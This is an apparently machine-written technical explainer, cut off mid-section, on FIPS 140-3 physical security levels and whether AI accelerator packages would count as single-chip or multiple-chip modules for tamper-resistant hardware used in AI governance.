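# FIPS 140-3 physical security levels for multiple-chip modules, applied to AI accelerators

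## The standard, the levels and the accelerator package

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 is the United States government's standard for hardware and software that hold cryptographic keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2019 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. It defines four security levels. At the upper levels, a device must withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it and can drill, heat or dissolve it.

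Those upper levels have drawn interest from the field of AI governance, where some proposals depend on AI chips that enforce rules even when their owner wants to evade them. The FIPS levels are the nearest existing measure of the physical resistance such a chip would need. The higher ratings usually go to hardware security modules (HSMs), which are sealed units that store keys and use them internally. An AI accelerator is much larger and hotter, and it is built for arithmetic.

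### Modules, laboratories and certificates

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to a cryptographic module. FIPS 140-3 is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, whose newest edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). The standard defines a module as the hardware, together with software or firmware, that implements security functions inside a cryptographic boundary, which is an explicitly defined perimeter around all the module's components.

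The vendor proposes where that perimeter runs, and it can enclose just one block of circuitry inside a larger chip. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), dated 30 November, includes such "sub-chip" modules from Samsung and KIOXIA. A certificate for such a block gives a buyer no assurance about the rest of the chip.

The boundary contains the sensitive security parameters (SSPs), which are the keys and other security data that the module must protect. Critical SSPs, such as private keys and passwords, must stay secret. Other SSPs are public, such as the key a device uses to check the signature on a firmware update. Anyone may read a public key, but an attacker who replaces it with their own can make the device accept forged firmware, so ISO/IEC counts unauthorised substitution as a compromise too. Zeroisation means erasing SSPs so that nobody can recover them.

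The certificates come from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The two governments announced it on 17 July 1995. Until then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office assessed encryption products for itself without standard requirements, and vendors had to support each office's evaluation separately.

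Under the programme, a vendor takes its module to an independent accredited laboratory, which tests it and sends CMVP a report. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, CMVP reviews the submission, resolves its comments with the laboratory and then adds the module to a public database. Alongside the certificate, CMVP publishes the module's security policy, which sets out the module's boundary, levels and operating rules. The policy is usually the best public source on what a certified device does to protect its keys.

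The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires US federal departments to use validated modules whenever they use cryptography to protect sensitive information, although they may substitute modules approved for classified use. The Canadian centre recommends validated modules to its own government's departments. Private companies may choose to adopt the standard, and vendors can sell them encryption without a certificate.

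The entitlement also covers less than marketing tends to suggest, because it applies to a particular module in a tested configuration. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of a customer running a software module on an operating system the laboratory did not test, which is outside the tested configuration even if the code is identical.

One example in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) pages is certificate 5581, for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library. The entry lists the standard (FIPS 140-3), the status (active), an overall level of 1 and a sunset date of 12 November 2031, after which the certificate will no longer be active unless the vendor renews it. It marks physical security as not applicable, since a library has no casing. It also includes a caveat that the program gives no assurance about the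 strength of keys loaded into the module from outside.

CMVP has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began. Hurst counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 in December 2026, and NIST had another 181 modules in process at the end of November. The programme's page lists over 1,000 active modules, but that figure probably still includes older certificates that have since lapsed. Validation can take long enough to matter commercially. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025, and the matching module received its certificate about 19 months later.

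### From FIPS 140-1 to the 2025 ISO edition

A working group from government and industry wrote the first version, FIPS 140-1, which appeared in 1994. The group wanted one scheme to cover data of very different value, from routine administrative records to million-dollar transfers and information on which lives depend. The scheme also had to work in guarded facilities, offices and completely unprotected locations. The group therefore defined four levels in each of eleven areas, a structure kept in every revision, so that a buyer could pay for as much protection as the setting required.

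FIPS 140-2 replaced FIPS 140-1 in 2001. NIST reviewed the new standard after five years but found no consensus for a successor until 2012, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) revised ISO/IEC 19790, their own version derived from the earlier FIPS texts. The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019. It took effect six months later, and CMVP began accepting submissions under it in September 2020.

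FIPS 140-3 is a short document with few requirements of its own. It adopts ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests, and lets CMVP adjust parts of both through NIST's SP 800-140 series. Separate implementation guidance interprets the requirements for particular technologies. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025) records 41 items in the first release of that guidance, against 104 for FIPS 140-2, because the ISO texts and the NIST publications had absorbed many of the old ones. Readers generally have to buy the requirements from ISO, whereas FIPS 140-2 printed its own in full.

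*Exciting News* (2025), from the testing laboratory atsec, announces new editions of the ISO standards, ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025. The first, which sets the requirements, rewords and rearranges the main clauses, adds some requirements and drops others, and has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. It also defines attestation, a process that lets an outside party securely verify a module's identity and characteristics. A regulator would want something close to this from an AI chip.

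It is unclear whether the new editions apply under FIPS 140-3. The 2019 text names the 2012 and 2017 editions but adds that the latest edition of each applies. NIST's practice suggests that the older pair still applies. Its *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* status page, updated in April 2026, still refers readers to the 2012 and 2017 documents and reminds them to check that their copy includes the 2015 corrections. Carolyn French, lead editor of the 2025 requirements standard, discussed its unclear points at a conference in Toronto in 2025, and atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025) reports that several will need guidance from CMVP. Most likely, then, FIPS 140-3 is in force in December 2026 with the 2012 requirements and the 2017 tests, and CMVP has yet to adopt the 2025 editions.

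CMVP stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 submissions in April 2022. It moved the remaining certificates to a historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may still buy and use modules on that list for existing systems, according to the overview page of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, but for other purchases the list is only a record.

A brochure that advertises "FIPS 140-2 Level 4" now describes a past validation. That validation is still useful evidence of physical protection because, according to NIST, the only major changes in FIPS 140-3 are new requirements on non-invasive attacks. In these attacks, an attacker learns secrets from signals such as power consumption without opening the device. The two standards also differ in smaller ways, so an old rating does not automatically convert to a new one.

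### Levels, areas and embodiments

The physical requirements rise steeply from one level to the next:

- Level 1 asks for ordinary production-grade components and no special physical protection.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating that visibly shows when someone has tried to get in.
- Level 3 demands a hard coating or a strong enclosure, with circuitry that zeroises the keys if someone opens a cover or door.
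- Level 4 surrounds a multiple-chip module with a tamper detection envelope, a sensing layer that triggers zeroisation when someone cuts, drills or dissolves it from any direction.

The cryptography is the same at all four levels. A Level 4 module may well run the same encryption algorithm, with keys of the same length, as a free Level 1 software library. The buyer of the Level 4 module pays extra for protection around the algorithm and its keys.

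Physical security is one of the eleven areas that FIPS 140-3 covers. The others are module specification, interfaces, roles and authentication, software and firmware security, the operational environment, non-invasive security, management of sensitive security parameters (SSPs), self-tests, life-cycle assurance and the mitigation of other attacks. A module receives a rating in each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of those ratings. For example, a device that earns Level 3 for physical security but Level 2 for authentication, and at least Level 2 everywhere else, has an overall level of 2.

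The overall level can therefore obscure the rating that matters for a given purpose. Apple has submitted hardware key stores to CMVP under the label "SL2/PHY3", which appears to mean Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. People also do the reverse in conversation, calling a product "Level 3" based on its casing alone. Readers concerned about physical attacks such as drilling can find the physical security rating on the certificate and the protections behind it in the security policy.

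The physical requirements also depend on the module's embodiment, the standard's word for its physical class. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, like the chip in a bank card. A multiple-chip embedded module has two or more connected chips inside a product that may not itself be physically protected, such as a plug-in card in a desktop computer. The card may be well sealed, but anyone with a screwdriver can open the computer and remove the card. In a multiple-chip standalone module, the whole enclosure is protected, as with an encrypting router or a secure radio. Software is given the class of the machine it runs on, so the Go library's certificate lists it as multiple-chip standalone.

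### Inside an accelerator package

The AI chip that a data centre buys is usually a package containing many pieces of silicon. One or more compute dies in the middle do the arithmetic. Beside them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of thin memory dies piled up and joined by vertical connections. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, so a part that its buyer counts as a single processor contains dozens of dies.

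The compute dies and the memory need thousands of very fine connections between them. In many designs, these connections run through an interposer, a thin layer, often made of silicon, on which the dies sit side by side. The interposer rests on the substrate, a thicker laminate that spreads the wiring out to the larger contacts on the underside of the package.

Many packages have a metal lid that protects the dies and spreads their heat, though some designs leave the dies exposed within a stiffening frame. A heatsink sits on top or, in liquid-cooled machines, a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. A current accelerator can draw a kilowatt or more, nearly all of which has to leave as heat through the top. Any protective layer between the dies and the cold plate would lie in the path of that heat.

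The package is mounted on a circuit board with voltage regulators, connectors to the host computer and to other accelerators, and often a flash memory chip that stores firmware. A vendor seeking a certificate could draw the cryptographic boundary around a small security processor inside one compute die, around the whole package, or around the board. The smallest boundary is the easiest to defend, but it excludes the HBM and the interposer wiring, which hold and carry the model and data that the accelerator is working on. A boundary around the board includes many more places an attacker could probe.

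AI governance needs tamper resistance because the likely attacker owns the chip. If a rule required every accelerator to report its location, or to refuse work beyond a licensed limit, the accelerator would sign its reports with a private identity key, and a regulator would trust them because no other device holds that key. An owner who extracted it could forge reports from an ordinary laptop. A governed accelerator would probably also hold secret keys for encrypted firmware and memory, plus the public keys with which it checks updates and licences. An owner who replaced one of those public keys could approve firmware with the rules removed. Tamper resistance makes both attacks harder, and zeroisation can destroy the identity key before an intruder reaches it, so that the opened chip can no longer pass as a compliant one. FIPS 140-3 gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors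 as examples of adversaries and leaves the module's operator to ensure that the protection is sufficient, but the operator of a governed accelerator may be the one trying to break it.

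## What each physical security level requires

ISO sells the requirements that FIPS 140-3 adopts, but NIST published earlier versions of the physical security clause in two public drafts. The July 2007 draft had five levels, and the December 2009 draft went back to four. Schaffer (2020) quotes several of the final requirements in *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)*, which amends the laboratory tests for them. For the rest, there are two summaries. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) is a primer for customers who build products around one of the company's chips, and atsec has a one-page table of the levels. The 2009 draft mostly agrees with these sources. The main differences are in the requirements for abnormal temperature and voltage, and in which security parameters a module has to erase.

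The 2009 draft's basic rule for every embodiment is that an attempt to enter or alter the module must have a high probability of detection, either during the attempt or afterwards from visible marks. A module that senses an attempt must act immediately to protect its SSPs. Even a module with sensors must have a coating, casing or seal that shows damage.

The requirements are cumulative, so a Level 4 module must also meet the rules for Levels 1 to 3, both the general ones and those for its own embodiment. Software that relies entirely on its host computer for physical protection is exempt from all of these requirements.

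### Levels 1 and 2

A Level 1 module needs production-grade components with standard passivation, a thin coat that protects the circuitry from environmental damage. An embedded module does not need an enclosure, but if it has one, the enclosure must also be production-grade. An ordinary plug-in card with exposed chips would probably pass. The 2009 NIST draft recommends this level where guards, locked rooms and administrative procedures already protect the equipment.

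At Level 2, someone who gets inside must leave traces. The vendor of an embedded module can choose between three ways of arranging this:

- It can cover the components with a tamper-evident coating or potting material (a resin that fills the space around them). The draft's examples are etch-resistant coatings and "bleeding paint", which releases a contrasting colour when someone scratches it.
- It can put the components in an enclosure that itself shows signs of tampering.
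- It can use an ordinary metal or hard plastic enclosure. Any doors or removable covers then need pick-resistant locks or tamper-evident seals.

The draft also allows tamper evidence only where two solid surfaces meet, presumably to stop a vendor from putting a seal across a ventilation grille and counting the grille as protected.

Level 2 does not require a module to keep an intruder out or erase a key. Its protection depends on someone inspecting the module and on the intruder caring what the inspection finds. The owner of a governed accelerator could open a Level 2 module, copy its identity key and leave the broken seal in place. The owner could then send forged reports until the next inspection, which might be months away.

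### Level 3

Level 3 is the first level that requires the module to resist physical attack. Under the 2009 draft, the vendor of an embedded module can either cover the circuitry with a hard, opaque coating or potting material, such as a hard epoxy, or use a strong enclosure built so that trying to remove or penetrate it would probably seriously damage the module.

In the draft, serious damage means that the module will not function, which does not guarantee that the keys are gone. An attacker who wants an accelerator's identity key does not need the accelerator to work afterwards if the memory holding the key survives. A company with thousands of accelerators could afford to ruin several while learning how to extract the key.

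Level 3 also requires tamper response, but only for modules that people can open. A module with a door, a removable cover or a defined maintenance access point must contain circuitry that immediately zeroises the critical SSPs when someone uses any of these. Under the NIST draft's wording, a module cast in a solid block of epoxy needs no intrusion sensor because it has no cover to open, although the draft's summary table lists tamper response at Level 3 without any condition. The final text seems to keep the condition, since atsec describes the Level 3 requirement as tamper detection and response "for covers and doors".

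Where the circuitry is present, it must keep working for as long as the module contains critical SSPs, including during storage and transit. A card removed from a server has no external power, so its designer must either supply a battery or ensure that the keys are erased when the card loses power.

The maintenance rule could make it awkward for a regulator to inspect a governed accelerator. The maintenance access interface covers every physical route to the module's contents that the vendor provides for authorised people, and the module must erase its keys when someone uses one. An inspector who opened the accelerator this way would therefore destroy the identity key that made its reports trustworthy. The regulator would have to inspect from outside or install a new identity afterwards.

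The draft requires the interval between tamper detection and zeroisation to be too short for an attacker to recover the data, but it sets no numerical limit. A vendor could reasonably argue for different intervals in different designs, because an attacker who has just lifted a lid needs more time to reach the key than one whose probe is already at the memory.

### Level 4

The potting or enclosure of a Level 4 embedded module sits inside a tamper detection envelope. The envelope must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding or dissolving before an attacker can reach or modify the internal components and their SSPs. Circuitry inside the module monitors the envelope continuously and zeroises the critical SSPs as soon as it detects tampering. As at Level 3, this circuitry must remain operational whenever there are critical SSPs to protect.

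One example in the 2009 draft is a flexible plastic sheet printed with a conductor that winds back and forth across it. A drill through the sheet is likely to break the conductor or connect it to a neighbouring stretch, and the monitoring circuit can detect the electrical change. Other examples are a package wound with wire and a brittle circuit that breaks when disturbed. The draft also lists "a strong enclosure", which must mean one with built-in sensing, because a plain steel box cannot detect a drill.

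The draft requires the envelope to respond only to damage sufficient for access to the internals. It gives no minimum hole size, so whether the envelope must respond to holes made by very fine tools is open to argument.

Multiple-chip standalone modules, such as encrypting routers, have the same basic obligation at Level 4, but the draft suggests more kinds of sensor for protecting the whole enclosure, including cover switches and ultrasonic, infrared or microwave motion detectors. The sensors would still have to detect drilling and dissolving, so a switch on the lid would not be enough by itself.

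The 2007 NIST draft included a stricter fifth level, which required multiple-chip modules to protect their critical SSPs from disclosure even if an attacker suddenly disabled the tamper circuitry. The module could, for instance, destroy the SSPs at the same moment. NIST removed the fifth level in 2009, along with this explicit rule. The remaining draft still required the response circuitry to stay operational, which arguably covers some of the same attacks but does not describe them.

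In the 2009 draft, tamper response zeroises only critical SSPs, such as private keys. According to AMD, tamper response in the final version should zeroise all unprotected SSPs, which can include public keys. For a governed accelerator, these could include the keys it uses to check firmware and licences.

The zeroisation requirement covers only unprotected parameters. The rules quoted by Schaffer exempt critical parameters that the module has encrypted and those inside another validated module embedded in it. The exemption for encrypted parameters is sensible because a module can keep a large encrypted key store in flash memory and erase only the short key that unlocks it. The exemption for embedded modules needs more care. If an accelerator's identity key sits in a separately validated security processor on the compute die, an intruder who breaks the outer envelope might find the key still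 present, protected only by the inner module. Schaffer's note sets no minimum security level for that inner module, so a regulator would have to check both certificates.

The chip vendor and the manufacturer of the finished product may have to share the work of meeting these rules. AMD's primer describes a block called SecMon that can monitor the chip's debugging port, receive signals from tamper sensors elsewhere in the product, and erase a key in battery-backed memory. The product manufacturer has to integrate the block and provide the coatings and enclosures. An accelerator vendor could divide the work similarly, putting the erasure circuitry on a compute die and leaving the sensing layer to whoever assembles the package or board.

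### Coating or envelope

The requirements for a single chip and an embedded module are similar at Levels 1 to 3 but differ more at Level 4. The table summarizes the 2009 draft, except for the temperature, voltage and fault rules, which come from the final text.

| Level | All hardware modules | Single-chip module | Multiple-chip embedded module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Nothing further | Production-grade enclosure, if it has one |
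| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering; internals hidden from view | Tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Tamper-evident coating, potting or enclosure, or an ordinary enclosure with locks or seals on any covers |
| 3 | Zeroisation when someone opens a cover or door; vents that block probing; a sensor or a laboratory test for abnormal temperature and voltage | Hard opaque coating, or an enclosure whose removal or penetration would probably wreck the chip | Hard opaque coating or potting, or a strong enclosure whose removal or penetration would probably wreck the module |
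| 4 | Sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against induced faults | Hard opaque coating that resists removal by force or solvent | Tamper detection envelope with continuous monitoring and immediate zeroisation |

In the NIST draft, a Level 4 coating on a single chip must be so hard and stick so firmly that peeling or prying it off would probably leave the chip unable to function. Any solvent that can dissolve the coating must also be likely to dissolve or seriously damage the chip. The coating does not have to sense anything, so it needs no battery and works equally well on a chip stored in a warehouse.

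At Level 4, an embedded module cannot rely on a coating alone, although two passages in the draft could suggest otherwise. The general rule for all embodiments allows either a removal-resistant coating or a tamper detection envelope. The rule for embedded modules requires either potting material or "an enclosure encapsulated by a tamper detection envelope". A vendor could read this as permission to use potting without an envelope.

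The rest of the draft rules out that reading. The next requirement is that the module continuously monitor its envelope, which would make no sense if the envelope were optional. The draft's summary table lists only the envelope for multiple-chip modules at Level 4, and the parallel rule for standalone modules clearly places the envelope around either potting or an enclosure. The general rule therefore offers two methods, and which one is available depends on the module's embodiment.

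The single-chip exception is almost certainly still in the final text, though the public evidence for it is less direct. The AMD and atsec summaries describe Level 4 as extending detection and response to the whole enclosure, and neither mentions an exception for single chips. But both cover the clause in a few lines without separating the embodiments. The final hardness requirement quoted by Schaffer still refers to coatings at Levels 3 and 4, and the 2012 ISO edition still has a subclause with separate requirements for each embodiment.

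Neither draft explains why the requirements are less strict for one chip than for several, but the wiring is a likely reason. On a single chip, the connections that carry secrets are microscopic and lie within the silicon die, to which the coating can bond directly. In a multiple-chip module, signals also travel between the chips along conductors that may be much easier to reach. An attacker could drill through hard potting to one of those conductors and read the traffic while the rest of the module kept working. Potting would slow the drilling, but only a sensor could trigger zeroisation before the drill reached the conductor.

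The practical difference is large because the vendor of a multiple-chip module must find room for the envelope, route every power and data connection through it, and keep the monitoring circuit powered from the moment secrets enter the module, possibly for years. An AI accelerator's heat must also escape through the envelope. It therefore matters a great deal whether validators would treat a package of bonded dies as a single chip.

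Under the final rules, a coated single chip needs some active circuitry at Level 4 to sense temperature and voltage. These sensors only have to handle abnormal operating conditions. Unlike the tamper circuitry of a multiple-chip module, they do not have to guard the coating while the chip is switched off.

### Opacity, vents, hardness and seals

From Level 2 upwards, the covering must prevent an attacker from learning about the critical parts of the module by looking at them. This requirement applies only to visible light, which the 2009 draft gives as wavelengths from 400 to 750 nanometres. The draft accepts opaque or translucent material, so some light may pass through as long as the internals stay hidden. AMD confirms that the final text has the same rule and lists it among the changes from FIPS 140-2. For the hard coatings at Level 3, the draft uses only the word "opaque", which appears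 to leave less room for translucent material.

The opacity rule does not cover X-rays or infrared light. NIST's 2007 draft would have required modules at its fifth level to be opaque to "non-visual radiation examination", such as X-rays, magnetic resonance imaging and thermal imaging. The 2009 draft has no such requirement, and neither AMD nor atsec reports one in the final text. A module can therefore meet the Level 4 opacity rule even if an X-ray image shows where its chips and larger conductors are, which could help an attacker plan where to drill. Silicon also transmits some near-infrared light, so a bare die that looks opaque to the eye can still reveal part of its circuitry to a suitable camera.

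At Level 2, ventilation holes must not let anyone see the module's construction by shining a visible light through them. At Level 3, they must also prevent undetected physical probing. The 2007 draft suggested at least one right-angle bend in the air path or a substantial obstruction. The 2009 NIST draft replaced this with a performance example: the design should defeat a single articulated probe, a jointed tool that might get around a simple bend.

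The vent rules would matter a good deal to a vendor that drew its boundary around an air-cooled board or server, but less for a liquid-cooled accelerator package, which needs no air holes. If a Level 4 module has holes, its designer must also keep them from creating a gap in the tamper detection envelope.

The final text adds a hardness rule that neither draft includes in its general requirements. As Schaffer quotes it, strong or hard enclosures, coatings and potting materials at Levels 3 and 4 must keep their strength and hardness over the module's intended temperature range for operation, storage and distribution. The vendor must publish the limits in the security policy. Laboratories check the hardness at both ends of the range.

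Epoxy tends to soften when hot and become brittle when cold, so someone might peel off a warm coating or crack a frozen one without damaging the parts beneath. An accelerator vendor would need a material that stays hard at the highest temperature the chip reaches in ordinary use.

The vendor chooses the intended temperature range, but an attacker does not have to stay within it. Heating a switched-off module beyond its published maximum might soften the potting. At Level 4, the envelope should still detect someone digging through the softened material, but a potted Level 3 module with no covers may have no way to detect it.

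From Level 3 upwards, each seal must be individually identifiable, for example by a unique number or hologram. Otherwise an attacker could remove a seal, open the cover and apply a new seal of the same type. The number helps only if someone has recorded it and checks it against the seal on the device. The 2007 NIST draft applied this rule from Level 2, but the 2009 draft and the final text apply it from Level 3.

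A seal cannot replace the other Level 3 protections. A removable cover must still trigger zeroisation when someone opens it, even if it has a seal.

### Temperature, voltage and induced faults

Chips can behave erratically outside their normal temperature and voltage ranges, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. For instance, a brief drop in supply voltage might make a processor skip the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware. The standard addresses this risk in two ways. Environmental failure protection (EFP) is circuitry that continuously measures temperature and voltage and reacts when either leaves the normal range. Environmental failure testing (EFT) is a laboratory test that exposes the module to abnormal conditions to show that they do not compromise its security.

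The final text differs most clearly from the drafts here:

| Version | No EFP or EFT needed | Vendor may choose EFP or EFT | EFP compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 draft | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 2009 draft | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 | No level |
| Final text | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Three sources support the last row. AMD and atsec both say that a module can use either EFP or EFT at Level 3 but must use EFP at Level 4. The requirements Schaffer quotes are consistent with this, since they apply the EFP response to Levels 3 and 4 and the EFT temperature procedure to Level 3. AMD presents the Level 3 rule as a change from FIPS 140-2, so a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate is not evidence that a module can handle abnormal temperatures and voltages.

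At Level 3, the vendor can choose between environmental failure protection (EFP) and environmental failure testing (EFT) separately for temperature and voltage. For example, it could fit a voltage sensor and have the laboratory test the effects of temperature. Under EFT, the module may respond to an abnormal condition by shutting down or zeroising its unprotected sensitive security parameters (SSPs), or it may continue to work normally. The security policy must state the normal ranges and whether the module shuts down or zeroises outside them.

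EFP requires the module to either shut down or immediately zeroise all unprotected SSPs when a reading leaves the normal range. Shutting down is enough even at Level 4. It ends an attack that depends on causing faults in a running chip, but it leaves the keys in place, so the attacker can try something else on the same device. Zeroisation would protect the secrets better, but it would also destroy a legitimate owner's keys whenever a cooling pump or power supply failed badly enough, so a data centre operator would probably prefer shutdown.

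The vendor also defines the normal range. A wide range reduces false alarms but lets an attacker push the conditions further before the module reacts. This tradeoff would be difficult for accelerators because their power demand can change sharply during ordinary work.

An attacker can cause errors in a chip with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, as well as with temperature or voltage. Level 4 therefore has a separate requirement for protection against fault induction, the deliberate creation of errors that undermine security. The 2007 draft placed this requirement at Level 5 and listed two causes, electrostatic discharge and electromagnetic radiation. The 2009 NIST draft moved it to Level 4 and shortened it to one sentence that specifies no particular type of fault. The final text keeps it at Level 4, according to AMD and atsec.

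The physical security clause does not deal with attackers who merely listen, because non-invasive attacks come under a separate requirement area.

### The 2025 edition

The foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) describes changes to the requirements only in general terms and lists none specific to physical security. The tables of contents of both editions include subclauses on the embodiments, general physical requirements, the requirements for each embodiment and environmental failure. The new edition gives EFP and EFT their own numbered subclauses.

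The most visible difference is that the subclause on individual embodiments shrank from about three pages in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) to about one page in its successor. The general requirements take up roughly two pages in both. ISO/IEC may have merged rules that the old edition repeated for each embodiment, or removed some of them. The page counts don't show which, or whether a single chip may still reach Level 4 with a coating.

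Embodiments still matter in the new edition, since the companion test standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), has a separate subclause of about five pages on the requirements for each one. The contrast between coating and envelope has probably survived in some form, but a vendor designing an accelerator for validation under the 2025 edition would need to check the purchased text before relying on it.

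## Does an accelerator package count as one chip or several

An accelerator package could plausibly count as either a single chip or a multiple-chip embedded module, and the classification determines whether it needs a tamper detection envelope at Level 4. CMVP has accepted a processor package with several dies as a single chip, but only at Level 1, where the physical requirements are almost the same for both.

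### The meaning of "chip"

FIPS 140-2 defines a single-chip module as one consisting of "a single integrated circuit (IC) chip" and a multiple-chip module as one in which "two or more IC chips are interconnected". The ISO text on which FIPS 140-3 is based keeps the same classes.

Both definitions depend on the word "chip", which FIPS 140-2 left undefined. Engineers use it for a die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and also for the packaged part that goes onto a circuit board. The two meanings rarely conflicted when most packages held one die.

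A vendor could argue that the package is a single chip because it has one part number, arrives sealed and is soldered to the board in one step. Its owner cannot swap a memory stack without specialist equipment. Counting dies would also reclassify many ordinary parts as multiple-chip devices, including each HBM stack and many flash memory chips, which often contain several stacked dies. The stricter Level 4 rule probably exists because an attacker can reach the wires between chips. That reason applies less here, since the wires on a silicon interposer are at most a few micrometres wide and run underneath the dies.

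The argument for the multiple-chip label is that manufacturers assemble the package from separate dies, each of which is already a working integrated circuit. The compute dies and the memory come from different wafers and usually from different companies. An older industry name for such a package is "multi-chip module". The wires between the dies also carry data between a processor and its memory, which is the kind of traffic that an envelope protects. Finer wires make probing harder but do not prevent it, and someone who removes the lid can dig between two dies without cutting into either.

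The test requirements in Schaffer slightly support the multiple-chip reading. Their list of what a hardware boundary may contain includes "substrates or other mounting surfaces" that carry the wiring between components, and an interposer fits that description well. But the list covers hardware modules of every embodiment, and a package with one die also has a substrate.

On the wording alone, the multiple-chip reading seems stronger. CMVP's practice so far points the other way.

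### What CMVP has accepted

A useful precedent is AMD's (2025) security policy for the cryptographic coprocessor in its EPYC "Turin" server processors (certificate 5085). The coprocessor is part of the input/output die, and Turin packages place up to sixteen compute dies around it. The policy still lists the embodiment as single-chip. It describes the input/output die as "a smaller die in the larger single chip embodiment", meaning the whole processor package, which measures about 72 by 75 millimetres.

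AMD connects these dies through the package substrate, where the wiring is coarser than on a silicon interposer. An accelerator vendor could therefore argue that its package is closer to a single chip than Turin is. But Turin has no HBM, so its certificate does not show how CMVP would treat memory dies from another manufacturer.

The certificate's physical security rating is also only Level 1, and the policy lists only an opaque sealing coat as physical protection. A multiple-chip module would have faced nearly the same physical requirements at that level, so neither the laboratory nor CMVP had much reason to contest the label.

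Apple (2024) used the single-chip label at physical Level 3 for the key store in its A13, A14 and A15 processors. The policy defines the physical boundary as the entire system-on-chip (SoC), a processor with many functions integrated into one part, and therefore classifies the embodiment as single-chip. It lists a system-in-package (several components in one package) embedded in hardened resin among the physical protections, but does not discuss how many dies the perimeter contains. The example therefore shows that a large SoC can hold the label at Level 3, but not whether a package of several dies can.

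A second policy from Apple (2024) covers older processors at Level 2, including the S3 to S7 used in the Apple Watch. Apple markets these watch parts as systems-in-package. The policy also calls them single-chip, but it is unclear whether the perimeter is the whole resin-filled package or only the processor inside it.

Axiado's AX3085 "System-In-Package", a security controller, may become another example. NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers modules under test at laboratories, lists it as under test since 18 April 2026. If it receives a certificate, its security policy will have to state its embodiment. The listing shows only that the vendor has a contract with a laboratory and has delivered the module and its documents, and CMVP does not yet have the details.

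Accelerators have begun to receive certificates too. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces a Level 2 validation for a GPU whose package combines a compute die with HBM.

None of these certificates is a general ruling. NIST's change log for its implementation guidance has no entry on multi-die packages between July 2023 and November 2026. CMVP also answers individual requests for guidance and posts its resolutions through a user forum, so a laboratory would need to check there too.

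A vendor could probably have an accelerator package classified as a single chip up to Level 3, where the requirements for single-chip and multiple-chip modules are similar. At Level 4, that classification would exempt the package from the tamper-detection envelope required of multiple-chip modules, so CMVP would have good reason to examine the claim more closely. A vendor planning a Level 4 package would be wise to get a written answer on the classification before finalizing the design.

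### Guidance 2.3.B and the root of trust

Most large chips do far more than cryptography, and their vendors do not want a laboratory to examine every circuit. Implementation guidance 2.3.B lets vendors submit a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem, which is a security block within a larger chip. The idea predates FIPS 140-3. Slides from the International Cryptographic Module Conference (ICMC, 2016) showed a subsystem boundary inside the chip's physical boundary.

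The process works as follows:

1. The vendor draws the cryptographic boundary around the security block, including its processor, its cryptographic circuits and any memory it needs.
2. It then identifies the physical boundary, which cannot be smaller than the whole chip.
3. The laboratory tests the block's functions, such as its algorithms and self-tests, at the cryptographic boundary.
4. It applies the physical security requirements at the outer surface of the chip.

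Turin illustrates the difference between the two boundaries. Its cryptographic boundary contains a small Arm processor, a random number generator, a cryptographic coprocessor and a few other components. Its physical boundary is the enclosure of the entire package. The compute dies are inside the physical boundary but outside the validated module.

A GPU's built-in root of trust, a small block on a compute die that checks firmware at startup and holds the GPU's identity key, would fit the same arrangement. For a Level 3 physical rating, the lid, coating or other covering of the whole chip would have to meet the requirements, including wherever heat leaves through the top. Hardening only the part of the die that contains the block would not be enough.

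Under the package reading, the covering also gives the rest of the accelerator some incidental protection, because an attacker must get through it to reach the HBM. But if the code that enforces a licence limit runs outside the root of trust, the laboratory does not need to examine that code. The root of trust could correctly sign a false report supplied by compromised code elsewhere on the GPU.

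Secrets can also leave the block. In the AMD policy, applications elsewhere in the package pass keys to the coprocessor in plaintext, and the coprocessor returns some keys in plaintext. That may be reasonable in a general-purpose processor, where the application owns the keys, but a governed accelerator would need to keep its identity key inside the root of trust at all times. The sub-chip label does not guarantee this, so a regulator would have to check for it in the security policy.

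Counting each die as a chip is the strict reading, and it makes the package a multiple-chip module, but it could end up protecting less of the accelerator. The smallest physical boundary for the root of trust is the whole package if the package counts as one chip, but might shrink to the die that contains the root of trust if each die counts as one. A vendor could then seek a single-chip certificate for that die alone, leaving the HBM and the interposer outside even the physical boundary. AMD did not take this route with Turin, and a laboratory might doubt that a die's own surface could meet the coating rules.

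In February 2026, NIST amended guidance 2.3.B so that several sub-chip subsystems can share one certificate if they meet the programme's conditions for listing modules together. This could help a vendor whose package has a security block on each of two compute dies, but it does not settle whether those dies count as one chip.

### What a vendor could exclude

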